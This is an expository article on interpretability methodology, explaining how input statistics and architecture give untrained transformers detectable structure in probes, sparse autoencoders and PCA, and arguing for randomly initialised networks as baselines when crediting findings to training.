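# Separating input statistics from learned computation in analyses of neural network activations

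## What activation analyses measure and where the structure can come from

An activation is the vector of numbers that a neural network computes at a given layer for a given piece of its input. Researchers collect many thousands of these vectors from a language model and look for structure in them, such as a direction that tracks grammatical number or a group of vectors that all come from legal text. Finding such structure is not enough to show that the network learned it in training, as researchers often conclude, because networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, show much of the same structure. Almost any vectors that a network computes from text are affected by input statistics, which are regularities in the text itself, such as how common each word is, which words tend to occur together, and how long documents are. Researchers therefore need to separate the effects of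 these statistics from learned computation, which is what the trained weights do to the input that random weights in the same architecture would not.

### From text to activations

Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. A tokenizer, which developers fix before training, cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of items. "Unwatchable" might become "un", "watch" and "able". The network then looks up each token in its embedding table, a matrix with one row of numbers for every vocabulary item. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, this table has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers each. The row depends only on token identity, meaning which vocabulary item is at that position, so at this stage "bank" gets the same row in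 a text about rivers as in a text about money.

A lookup table carries no information about word order, so the network also needs a position encoding. GPT-2 adds a different vector to each embedding depending on its position in the text. Many later models instead rotate certain vectors inside their attention layers by an angle that grows with the position.

After that come the layers, each with two parts. Attention moves information between positions. For every token it computes a query, a key and a value, each by multiplying the token's current vector by a weight matrix. The match between one token's query and the other tokens' keys then sets the proportions in which the layer mixes their values. The second part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function (setting negative numbers to zero, for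 instance) and multiplies by another matrix. Neither part overwrites what came in. Both add their output to a running vector, the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the activation at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and the sum collects everything that the attention and MLP parts have added so far. For the present subject the term to watch is $h_0$. The token's embedding is one term of the activation at every later layer, and the wiring alone guarantees this, whatever values the weights have.

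Before training, developers set a transformer's weights at random, commonly by drawing each one from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.02. The embedding table is also random, so the rows for "dog" and "puppy" are at first no more alike than those for "dog" and "tax". Still, "dog" gets the same row each time it occurs, and a random layer is a fixed function of its input. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that a transformer with such weights almost surely gives different activations to different inputs, so the activations preserve the information in the text, though possibly in a form that is hard to use.

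### What the analyses do

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts some property of the text from an activation $h$. It computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $g$ turns the result into probabilities. The researcher fits $W$ and $b$ on labelled examples and keeps the language model's weights fixed. The probe's accuracy on unseen examples measures how well a linear rule predicts the property from the activation. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), for example, the probe predicts which of nine sentences the experimenters injected into the model at an earlier layer. The experimenters also record the model's answer to the same question, since information that a probe can decode from an activation may never reach the model's output.

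A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It rewrites each activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, give the form

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is a direction and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly it is active. They train the autoencoder to reproduce $x$ while paying a penalty for the total of the $f_i$, which pushes most of them to zero. Each hidden unit $f_i$ is a latent, and many papers call it a feature. The dictionary is much larger than the vector: Bricken and colleagues decomposed the activity of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 latents. The motive is the hypothesis of superposition, on which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. That can work if only a few features are active at a time.

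Tens of thousands of latents are too many to read through by hand, so researchers use a language model to write a short explanation of each one, such as "legal citations", from passages in which it is active. A language model then uses the explanation to predict where the latent is active in other passages, and the auto-interpretability score measures how well it does. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses a version called fuzzing, in which some tokens in the passages are marked and the model judges whether the marks are in the right places. The score measures how well an explanation fits a latent's firing pattern, not how interesting the pattern is, so a latent that fires only on the word "the" could score very well.

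Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Plotting the activations along the first two directions gives a two-dimensional picture. Clustering algorithms sort the vectors into groups of near neighbours. In both cases the researcher colours the points by some known property and checks whether the colours separate. Vargas, Tsou and colleagues did this in *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* (2023) with tweets from two sources, 1.6 million labelled for sentiment automatically from emoticons and 359 labelled by hand. The two sources were visibly separate in the final-layer activations of five out of six language models.

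### Five sources of structure

The structure found in an activation analysis can come from the input distribution, the architecture and tokenizer, the trained embedding table, the computation in later trained layers, or the analysis method itself. Most findings probably come from several of these.

The tweets illustrate the effect of the input distribution. Vargas and colleagues point out that activations are a function of the text, so two sets of activations can have different distributions only if the texts differ. They wanted to detect that difference, and the plot is good evidence of it. It is much weaker evidence about the models, because the tweets differed before any network processed them. Training a classifier without the network is one way to find out how much the text contributes. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes such a control, which trains the same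 classifier on weighted counts of three- to five-character strings from the text. The control's accuracy measures how well the classifier does without the language model.

The architecture contributes the residual stream, which carries each token's embedding forward, and the tokenizer determines what the tokens are. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) reports relevant results from 247 tasks in 42 languages. In each task, a probe predicts a grammatical property of a word, such as its case or tense, from the activations of a multilingual model, either mBERT or XLM-RoBERTa. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

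| Network that the probe reads | mBERT | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None (always guess the most common label) | 41.0 | 41.0 |
| All weights random | 67.0 | 70.1 |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | 73.5 | 74.7 |
| Fully trained | 90.4 | 91.8 |

With all weights random, XLM-RoBERTa is still three points ahead, and no training of the network can account for that. The two models have the same depth and width, but XLM-RoBERTa's vocabulary is twice as large, so the tokenizer is the likeliest reason. (Developers fit a tokenizer to a body of text, which means that some statistics of language get in even before training.)

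Putting the trained embedding table back under random layers adds four to seven points. Trained embeddings contributed more in older networks. In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) fed pre-trained word vectors through recurrent networks with random weights and trained only a classifier on top. On a standard set of film-review sentences, their best random network classified 83.0% of the sentiments correctly, against 83.5% for InferSent, a trained sentence encoder of the time. The average difference over ten tasks was 1.7 points. They concluded that most of the power of such systems came from the word embeddings. The results in the grammar table suggest that this does not carry over to transformers, where training the layers as well adds about 17 points.

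Those 17 points come from the computation of the later trained layers, which is what people usually mean when they say that a network has learned a concept. But the size of the gain depends on the baseline. A probe that reads the trained embedding layer directly, with no random layers on top, gets 80.0% for mBERT and 82.2% for XLM-RoBERTa. Random layers evidently make the embeddings harder to read, and the later trained layers add only about ten points over the embeddings alone. Both comparisons are valid, but they answer slightly different questions, so a paper that reports one of them should make clear which.

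Another way to isolate the effect of the trained weights is to remove structure from the input. *From Noise to Narrative* (2025) describes SAEs trained on the activations of CLIP, a pre-trained vision model, while it processed 1.3 million samples of pure random noise. Many of the resulting latents corresponded to coherent visual concepts. Noise contains no such concepts, so the trained network seems to be their source. However, the experimenters ran real photographs through the model to identify what the latents represented, so that step did depend on natural input.

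Structure can also come from the analysis method. PCA gives perpendicular directions even where, as Barez and colleagues note, the underlying features overlap. Many clustering algorithms return as many groups as the researcher asked for. SAEs give sparse latents because their training rewards sparsity, and the result is not unique. In his notes to *Methodological disaster zone*, a 2026 song about interpretability research, Christopher Potts gives the example of a concept that can occupy one latent or be split across several, with the same penalty if the total activation is the same. Probes can fit chance patterns in their training data. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), probes fitted to shuffled labels, which have no relation to the text, mostly scored below 0.56 on two-way tasks but reached 0.585 on one.

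The choice of cut-off also affects how much structure an untrained model appears to have. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for readable features among the individual dimensions of three language models, using a score on which 0.5 is chance. The trained models scored between 0.76 and 0.84, and randomly initialised copies scored between 0.60 and 0.68. The paper counts a feature as discoverable if it scores at least 0.75. By that standard, two of the random models had no discoverable features out of 175 and the third had 11. It is therefore fair to say that the random models had almost no discoverable features, and also that they scored clearly above chance.

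### What a gap between two scores supports

In an example with invented numbers, a probe uses activations from a middle layer of a trained model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with 80% accuracy. A new probe of the same design, fitted on the same reviews to the same model with random weights, reaches 68%. Half of the reviews are positive, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

The 30-point gap between 80 and 50 supports the claim that a linear classifier can recover sentiment from these activations, but it doesn't show where the sentiment information came from. The 18-point gap between 68 and 50 shows that a fair amount of that information is available without training the network. The probe was still trained on labelled reviews, and that may be enough. If "dreadful" has a similar effect on the random network's activations each time it appears, the probe can learn to associate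 that effect with bad reviews. The probe's accuracy is therefore weak grounds for saying that the random network represents sentiment.

What the researcher can credit to training is the 12 points between 80 and 68, and even then only to training as a whole. A trained embedding table that puts "dreadful" close to "awful" could in principle produce all 12, because the probe would then cope with words that it had rarely met. To give the credit to the later layers, the researcher needs a further comparison, with a network that keeps its trained embeddings. (How to choose the randomised network is a subject of its own.)

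Of the 30 points above chance, 18 are available without training. This does not show that 60% of what the probe finds in the trained model is word identity, because accuracies are not additive and the trained model may get the same easy reviews right in a different way.

The gap also has to be larger than the noise. If the two test scores are independent and each rests on $n$ reviews, the standard error of their difference is $\sqrt{(0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.68 \times 0.32)/n}$. With 1,000 reviews, that is about 2 points, so a 12-point gap is very unlikely to be chance. The standard error rises to 8 points with 59 reviews, and the same gap could well be chance.

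Vargas and colleagues fitted a linear sentiment probe to 300 of their hand-labelled tweets and tested it on the other 59, repeating the procedure to average out some of the noise. Test accuracy was 86.3% on pre-trained GPT-2 and 57.8% on GPT-2 with random weights, a difference that is hard to attribute to the small test set. On the training tweets, however, the probe for the random network reached 85.7%. Someone who looked only at that figure would conclude that the untrained network encoded sentiment, when the probe had mostly memorised the 300 tweets.

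A claim that a property can be decoded from activations applies to one network, one layer, one set of texts and one kind of probe, and a good score on unseen examples is enough to establish it. Claiming that training made the property decodable requires at least two networks, because the trained network has to be compared with what it would have shown without training. Neither claim implies that the model uses the property. To show that, Barez and colleagues ask for interventions, in which the experimenter alters the activation and sees whether the output changes.

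A probe that scores well on a random model may be correctly measuring what is in the activations. The mistake is to attribute the result to training. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) takes the purpose of probing to be finding out what a model acquired in pre-training, and infers that an ideal probe should have low accuracy on a random model. In *Learning to Read Out*, the probe scored between 0.86 and 0.89 on three families of numerical tasks when applied to an untrained language model. The paper attributes this to the probe learning a value for each number from its token. No pair of numbers appeared in both the fitting and the test examples, but individual numbers did, so the probe could reuse the values it had learned. On these tasks, even a near-perfect score after training would not show that the model had learned to compare numbers.

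## How token identity, position, length and sparsity pass through random layers

A probe can learn a value for each number from an untrained network only if each number's token leaves a recognisable trace in the activations. Random layers preserve traces of several properties of the text. Short calculations give the rough size of each trace, assuming the weights are independent random draws with mean zero.

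### Token and position vectors in the residual stream

Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, writes each step of the residual stream as

$$h_s^{\ell+1} = h_s^{\ell} + \begin{cases} W_O W_V \sum_t A_{st}\,\tilde h_t^{\ell} & \text{(attention)} \\ W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1 \tilde h_s^{\ell}) & \text{(MLP)} \end{cases}$$

Here $s$ and $t$ are positions, $A_{st}$ is the weight that position $s$ gives to position $t$, and $\tilde h$ is the activation after LayerNorm, which rescales each vector to a standard length. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Alekseev's theory covers transformers in which every position attends to every other, and the measurements are on vision models, but the equation has the same form in a language model.

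The last matrix in each update, $W_O$ or $W_2$, has mean zero and is independent of the vector it multiplies. The updates therefore average to zero over random draws of the weights, and the expected inner product of $h^\ell$ with the starting vector $h^0$ is $|h^0|^2$ at every depth. The updates don't cancel the token and position vectors, but they gradually reduce their share of the activation, because each update is nearly perpendicular to the current activation and so adds to its squared length. The cosine between an activation and its starting vector is therefore about $|h^0|/|h^\ell|$, which falls with depth. Alekseev derives that the squared length grows in proportion to depth, as do Kedia, Zaidi and colleagues (2024) in *Transformers Get Stable*. The formulae of Kedia and colleagues stayed within 10% of measured values in models of up to 768 layers.

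The cosine between an activation and its starting vector can fall very fast. In the smallest GPT-2, with random weights of standard deviation 0.02, each coordinate of a token vector has variance 0.0004, and adding a position vector drawn the same way doubles this to 0.0008. The first MLP's update has a calculated variance of about 0.13, over 160 times as large, and the cosine is down to about 0.08 after one block. (GPT-2 actually starts its output matrices at a smaller scale, which reduces the ratio from 160 to about 7.) The residual connections keep the embedding as a term in every later activation, but that term can be very small relative to the rest.

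The update also carries information about token identity, because it is a fixed function of the token and position vectors. A word that recurs in a similar context therefore gets a similar update. How similar the updates are depends on how random layers change the angles between vectors.

### What random matrices and nonlinearities do to similarity

Let $W$ be a matrix with $m$ rows whose entries are independent normal draws with mean zero and variance $1/m$. For any two fixed vectors $x$ and $y$,

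$$\mathbb{E}[(Wx)\cdot(Wy)] = x\cdot y, \qquad \text{Var}[(Wx)\cdot(Wy)] = \frac{|x|^2|y|^2 + (x\cdot y)^2}{m}$$

Each row contributes $x \cdot y/m$ on average, which gives the expectation, and summing $m$ independent rows gives the variance. For vectors of length 1, the typical error is between $1/\sqrt{m}$ and $\sqrt{2/m}$, or 0.036 to 0.051 when $m$ is 768. Rescaling the weights multiplies every inner product by the same factor and does not change the expected angles. This agrees with the rule in *Transformers Get Stable* that a random linear layer does not change the correlation between two inputs with mean zero.

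ReLU does change the angles. If $\theta$ is the angle between two inputs to a wide random ReLU layer, the cosine between the outputs is close to

$$\cos\theta + \frac{\sin\theta - \theta\cos\theta}{\pi}$$

The added term is never negative, so the layer somewhat reduces the angle between any two vectors. Pairs with smaller angles before the layer also have smaller angles after it. GELU, the smoother function that GPT-2 uses in place of ReLU, multiplies its input $z$ by $\Phi(z)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Its effect depends on the standard deviation $s$ of its input. Tsuchida, Pearce and colleagues (2020) derive an exact formula in *Avoiding Kernel Fixed Points*, and the last column of the table applies it with $s = 1$.

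| Cosine before the layer | After ReLU | After GELU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.18 |

At GPT-2's usual initialisation, $s$ is only about 0.55, and the distortion is smaller still. Two occurrences of a word at different positions start with a cosine of about 0.5, because they share the token vector but not the position vector, while two different words at different positions start near 0. Ignoring attention, the first MLP's updates have a cosine of about 0.51 for the repeated word and 0.11 for the different words. That difference is easy to detect with random errors of around 0.04, even though the network has not been trained to recognise the word.

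Tsuchida and colleagues credit the ReLU formula to work by Cho and Saul from 2009. Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights*, proved that a single random layer follows it closely with high probability, but they also stated that such a layer shrinks the distance between two points more if the angle between them is small. That would make random layers useful for classification, since they would draw members of the same class together. Gulcu and Güngör (2019), in *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"*, found a sign error in the distance result. The angle formula survives, but the corrected distance is

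$$|\text{ReLU}(Wx) - \text{ReLU}(Wy)|^2 \approx \tfrac{1}{2}|x-y|^2 - \frac{|x||y|}{\pi}(\sin\theta - \theta\cos\theta)$$

so the layer shrinks distances *more* when the angle is large. The squared distance comes out at between a quarter and a half of what it was. A random layer of this kind passes on the class structure that is already in its input, slightly blurred, and does nothing to sharpen it.

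Vectors become more similar in direction with each random ReLU layer. Perpendicular vectors have a cosine of 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. Tsuchida and colleagues show that very deep ReLU networks without residual connections map all inputs of the same length to nearly the same output direction, and that GELU networks can avoid this.

In a transformer, the residual stream slows the process and attention speeds it up. Alekseev tracks two averages, the squared length $q$ of an activation and the inner product $p$ between activations at different positions, both divided by the number of dimensions. Their ratio $c = p/q$ is the cosine. With LayerNorm and uniform attention over a long text, an attention layer adds $a\,c$ to both $q$ and $p$, because every position receives the same average. An MLP layer adds $b$ to $q$ and $b\,\kappa(c)$ to $p$, where $\kappa$ is the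 ReLU formula above. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the scale of the weights. If $a$ and $b$ are both 1, $q$ starts at 1 and $c$ starts at 0.2, then $c$ is 0.41 after one attention-MLP block and 0.53 after two.

In these equations $c$ keeps rising slowly towards 1. Kedia and colleagues cite earlier work in which all tokens had nearly the same activation after 12 random layers, and they show that dropout (zeroing some values at random) or a smaller initial scale prevents this. An untrained network can thus have high cosine similarity between activations. This similarity is less of an obstacle to a probe, because the shared part is roughly a constant that the probe's intercept can absorb. The probe relies on the differences between tokens, which shrink relative to the whole activation but don't vanish.

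Word frequency also affects the similarities from the start. The chance that two randomly chosen positions in a text hold the same token is the sum of the squared token probabilities. Kedia and colleagues assume Zipf's law, in which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, and estimate this chance as roughly $\pi^2/(6 \log^2 |V|)$ for a vocabulary of size $|V|$. With 32,000 tokens it is about 1.5%. They checked the estimate as part of a prediction for BERT, which also adds a vector indicating which of two text segments a token belongs to. The predicted correlation between input vectors was 0.227, close to the measured 0.221. However, nearly all of the 0.227 comes from the segment vectors, so the result tests the word-frequency estimate only weakly.

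### Attention as an average of earlier tokens

The match between a query and a key depends on two random matrices, and with small weights it is close to zero for every pair of tokens. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, calculate that at GPT-style initialisation the scores that determine the attention weights have a variance of about 0.0079. Their standard deviation is then about 0.09, so a typical weight is within a tenth or so of an equal share. In a language model with causal attention, meaning that each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, the output at position $m$ is approximately

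$$o_m \approx W_O W_V \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{n=1}^{m} e_n$$

where $e_n$ is the vector at position $n$ after LayerNorm. Apart from what the position vectors add, the sum does not depend on the order of the words. It is a bag of words: each vocabulary item's vector, multiplied by the proportion of the text so far that consists of that item, and then passed through a random matrix. A probe on a late position could therefore do reasonably well at guessing the topic of a document, or which language it is in, from an untrained model.

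Individual words become harder to detect in an average of word vectors as more words are added. If the $m$ words are all different and their vectors are nearly perpendicular, the average's length and its cosine with any one of the words are both about $1/\sqrt{m}$, or 0.1 for 100 words. In 768 dimensions, a word that has not occurred has a cosine of around ±0.036 by chance. A probe can therefore tell fairly well whether a particular word was among the last 100, but hardly at all whether it was among the last 1,000, unless the word was common or the probe has a lot of training data. Recurrent networks keep more of the local order. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) recovered neighbouring words better from untrained recurrent networks than from any trained ones.

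The average also carries information about position. Chi and colleagues show that each coordinate of $o_m$ has variance $d^2\sigma^4/m$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the weights. With $d = 768$ and $\sigma = 0.02$, this is 0.094 at the first position and 0.0002 at position 512. To test whether a classifier could use the difference, they fed sequences of 512 random vectors, whose content could not indicate position, to random, frozen transformers without position encoding. A small classifier trained on the activations predicted position better than the best constant guess, which is off by 128 positions on average, and it did better with more layers. The effect depends on causal attention. In a model such as BERT, where every token attends to the whole text, the variance is the same at every position.

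Neighbouring positions therefore also resemble each other. The averages at positions $m$ and $m'$, with $m < m'$, share $m$ words, and if the words are all different, the cosine between the averages is $\sqrt{m/m'}$. This is 0.95 for positions 90 and 100, and 0.32 for positions 10 and 100. In *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025) observed such a pattern in both trained and randomly initialised models, and suggest that a transformer could use it to reconstruct token order.

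Real text weakens the effect because words repeat. Chi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that Zipf's law could give a better estimate. With the 1.5% figure from above, the squared length of the average falls roughly as $1/m + 0.015$ rather than $1/m$. The two terms are equal at about position 65, after which the length changes much more slowly, so it should distinguish early positions much better than late ones.

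GPT-2 has a more direct source of position information in its position vectors. These are random before training, but each position has the same vector in every text, so a probe can learn to recognise a position just as it learns to recognise a word. Models that rotate their queries and keys add no such vector to the residual stream, and the rotation has little effect on the output while attention is this close to uniform. The causal average is therefore probably their main source of position information before training.

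### How length adds up

Many analyses represent a sentence as the sum of its tokens' activations. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) proposed in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* that sentence length can be decoded from this sum in an untrained model because GELU's output has a positive mean.

Suppose that the input $z$ to one hidden unit of an MLP is normal with mean 0 and variance $s^2$. Integration by parts gives $\mathbb{E}[z\Phi(z)] = s^2\,\mathbb{E}[\varphi(z)]$, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. The expectation on the right is the density at zero of a normal variable with variance $1 + s^2$, so

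$$\mathbb{E}[\text{GELU}(z)] = \frac{s^2}{\sqrt{2\pi(1+s^2)}}$$

Kedia and colleagues obtain the same expression through a longer derivation, and also give an expression for the variance. At $s = 1$, the mean is 0.28 and the standard deviation is 0.59. The sum over $n$ tokens has a mean of $0.28n$ and, if the tokens' values are independent, a standard deviation of $0.59\sqrt{n}$.

| Tokens in the sentence | Mean of the sum | Standard deviation of the sum |
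|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.41 | 1.31 |
| 20 | 5.64 | 2.63 |

The means differ by 4.2, and the difference between two such sums has a standard deviation of 2.9. If we treat the sums as normal, a single hidden unit would therefore rank a 20-token sentence above a 5-token one a little over 90% of the time.

Independence is a strong assumption, because sentences repeat words and activations at different positions are quite similar even in a random network. If the unit's values for any two tokens have correlation $r$, the variance of the sum increases by a factor of $1 + (n-1)r$. With $r = 0.2$, the standard deviation for 20 tokens is 5.8 instead of 2.6. This is about as large as the mean, so a single unit predicts length poorly. But the layer has 3,072 hidden units, each with independently drawn weights. Averaging over all of them divides the standard deviation by about 55, to 0.1, and leaves the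 mean at 5.64, so the dependence between tokens hardly matters for a probe that can pool the units.

Researchers usually read the residual stream rather than the hidden units, and the hidden units' positive mean takes a different form there. The second MLP matrix has equally many positive and negative entries, so the average over the coordinates of the update is close to zero. But the positive mean causes the MLP to add the same vector, in a random direction, at every token. At $s = 1$ this shared vector accounts for about 19% of the squared length of a typical update, which is why the table of cosines shows 0.19 for updates from unrelated tokens. In a sum over $n$ tokens, the shared part grows like $n$, while the rest, which varies from token to token, grows like $\sqrt{n}$. If the squared length of one update is 1, the shared part of the sum has squared length 4.7 for 5 tokens, against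 4.1 for the rest. For 20 tokens the figures are 75 and 16. A linear regression can therefore estimate the number of tokens from the shared direction alone.

At GPT-2's usual initialisation the mean is smaller, about 0.11, and the shared vector makes up about 11% of the squared length, so the effect is weaker but of the same kind. A linear probe can also get a sentence's length from the sum of its position vectors, because the sum has one term per token and the probe can count the terms by giving every position vector the same score. Whether the researcher sums or averages the tokens matters more than the initialisation or the position vectors. With an average, the shared vector is the same for short and long sentences, so a linear probe can no longer get the length from it. Some trace of length remains in how much the average varies, since a long sentence averages out more of the differences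 between its tokens.

### Sparse structure in the input

Suppose that the input to a layer already has the form that a sparse autoencoder looks for, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the dictionary's directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a weight matrix gives

$$Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z$$

The directions are now the columns of $WD$, but $z$ is unchanged, so the same few features are active on each example. If $W$ is random and has enough rows, the angles between the new directions are also nearly the same as those between the old ones. Heap and colleagues use this argument to show that matrix multiplication preserves superposition, and they note that the argument still holds when a little normal noise is added to $x$.

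An untrained transformer's embedding layer is an extreme case of sparse input. The vector for "dog" is $Dz$, where $D$ holds the random embedding table and $z$ has a 1 in the entry for "dog" and zeros in the other 50,256. Nothing in the table is meaningful, but the data are as sparse as possible because each vector has only one active "feature", which is the token itself. Adding a position vector brings the number of active features to two. The attention average is much less sparse, because its $z$ holds the frequencies of all the tokens so far.

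Nonlinear layers need a separate argument. Giryes and colleagues prove that the input to one random ReLU layer can be recovered from its output, with an error that depends on how simple the data are. For data that combine $k$ directions out of $L$, the error is of the order of $\sqrt{k \log(L/k)/m}$ in a layer with $m$ units. With one active word out of 50,257 and 3,072 units, this is about 0.06 times an unspecified constant. But recoverability is a weaker property than having the form $(WD)z$. ReLU maps a single feature at varying strengths to a single direction, which suits a sparse autoencoder, but its output for two features together is generally not the sum of its outputs for each. The sparse form should therefore be most accurate when one feature dominates.

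In the first of their toy models, Heap and colleagues drew three features from a Lomax distribution, which mostly gives small values and occasionally a very large one. With their settings, the chance of exceeding $t$ is $1/(1+t)$, so half of the values are below 1 and one in a hundred is above 99. They projected 10,000 samples into two dimensions with a random matrix and passed the result through a random two-layer MLP with ReLU. When plotted, the input has a long arm for each feature, made up of the samples in which that feature is large. The output also has arms, with fewer points between them. The researchers took this as a hint that the random network had amplified the sparse structure rather than just preserving it. Three features in two dimensions are weak evidence, but the result motivated a larger test.

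The experimenters generated 512 features as random directions in 256 dimensions, with about five active in each sample, and again used a random two-layer MLP. Sparse autoencoders trained on the MLP's inputs recovered the true directions almost perfectly, provided that they had enough latents and a suitable sparsity penalty. The experimenters had no true directions to compare with for the outputs, so they measured how sparse an autoencoder could be while still explaining a given share of the variance. They ran the same procedure on a control dataset of normally distributed data with the same mean and standard deviation.

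Before the MLP, the autoencoders could be much sparser on the toy data than on the control, as expected. After the MLP, they could be only slightly sparser on the toy data. Heap and colleagues conclude that random MLPs produce fairly sparse outputs whatever the input.

They repeated the test on 400,000 GloVe vectors, which are pre-trained word embeddings from 2014, using a single random seed. The vectors could be reconstructed more sparsely than their control, though by a smaller margin than the toy data. Passing either set through a random MLP made it easier to reconstruct sparsely.

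A random network's activations may have sparse structure because the network preserves sparsity already in the text or because it creates its own. Heap and colleagues find some support for both explanations and leave open which matters more in transformers. A linear function of normally distributed data is also normally distributed, so random matrices alone cannot create sparse features from the control data, and any that appear must come from the nonlinearity.

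I would be cautious about calling the result "features". A random MLP stretches some directions more than others, and when a few directions hold most of the variance, an autoencoder can explain more of it with fewer latents even if no sparse features are present. If the control matches only the mean and standard deviation of the data, correlations between the dimensions of GloVe vectors could also account for part of their advantage. The toy data would allow a more direct test because the experimenters know which features were active in each sample. They could check whether the latents found after the MLP are active on the same samples as the original features, as expected if the MLP preserved those features rather than creating new ones.

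## Four views of structure that appears without training

Researchers who agree that token identity, position, length and sparsity produce detectable structure in a random network's activations can still disagree about what this implies. Some use the random network as the baseline for every claim about learning. Others think that trained networks clearly contain more than random ones, but that the usual scores are too coarse to show it. Some prefer to remove the input statistics and study what remains, and others argue that information inherited from the input was never a confound. These views overlap. Heap and colleagues, for example, use random networks to check sparse autoencoders but also accept that trained networks have richer features.

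### A random network as the zero point

This argument began with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered for an image classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noted that some of these maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects in a picture. An edge detector has no access to the classifier, so it cannot explain the classifier's decisions, however convincing the outlines look.

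Their general argument is about invariances, meaning changes to the model or the data that leave a method's output the same. If a task needs the output to change, the invariance rules out the method for that task. A classifier's weights encode what it has learned, so a map that stays the same when the experimenter replaces the weights with random values is no help in debugging the classifier. A second test retrains the network on shuffled labels. If the map for a CT scan stays the same after the network has learned randomly assigned diagnoses, the original map did not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

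Heap and colleagues apply this to activations. They ask that the metrics for an interpretability method separate learned features from artefacts of the data or the architecture. A finding is evidence of learning only to the extent that it is more likely in a trained network than in an untrained one. If readable latents are equally common in both, finding some is not evidence about what the network learned.

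*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the argument in statistical terms. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for testing many regions at once. A random network can serve as a similar control, but correcting for multiple tests is often not enough for networks. In the invented film-review example, the probe on the random network beat guessing by 18 points, and no such correction would remove that difference.

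The paper's remedy is to use randomised networks as the null hypothesis. The researcher runs the whole analysis on $B$ networks with fresh random weights and counts the number $k$ that score at least as high as the trained one. The p-value is $(k+1)/(B+1)$, so if 20 random networks all score lower, it is 1/21, just under 0.05.

However, a saliency method can fail these tests because of the images and task used, according to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021). If a picture contains only one object, a map that highlights the object could be right for the trained network and still look like the random network's map. The experimenters therefore built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, the maps for trained and random networks did differ, and guided backpropagation, which had failed the original tests, passed.

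Probing has a similar problem. If word identity nearly solves a task, trained and random networks will both do well on it, and the small gap between them is mainly a result of the task. A failed comparison therefore shows only that this score on this task is no evidence of learning, not that the method could never detect learning or that the network learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the comparison a low bar, since several incompatible explanations of the trained network may all pass it.

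### Richer features than the scores show

Bricken and colleagues accept that activations reflect both the text and what the model does to it. They also allow that interesting latents could in theory be correlations in the text that the first part of the model has projected into a different space. But their sparse autoencoder is trained only on the activations, with no information about what the rest of the model does with them. Suppose a latent is active on Arabic text, and turning it up makes the model produce more Arabic. The autoencoder's training did not cause this match between when the latent is active and what it does, so the match must be a property of the model.

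This is probably the best argument for crediting latents to the model, though single-word latents need care. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and produce its output, and the residual stream carries the embedding forward. Even before training, a latent that tracks "dog" will therefore tend to make "dog" more likely as the next word. The match is more convincing when the latent promotes words that differ from the ones that activate it.

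Bricken and colleagues also compared their model's latents directly with those from a copy of the model with shuffled weights. The copy had many latents for single tokens, and others that fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code. The team could not find sensible interpretations for the second kind, and concluded that training creates richer structure in the activations than the distribution of tokens alone does.

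A summary score could easily miss such a difference, because simple patterns are the easiest to explain. Take two dictionaries of latents with invented auto-interpretability scores:

| Network | Latents | Share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Fire on one token | 90% | 0.90 |
| Random | No clear pattern | 10% | 0.50 |
| Trained | Fire on one token | 40% | 0.90 |
| Trained | Respond to something subtler, such as formal apologies | 60% | 0.83 |

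Both averages come to 0.86. If the subtler latents were a little harder to explain, the trained network would even score lower.

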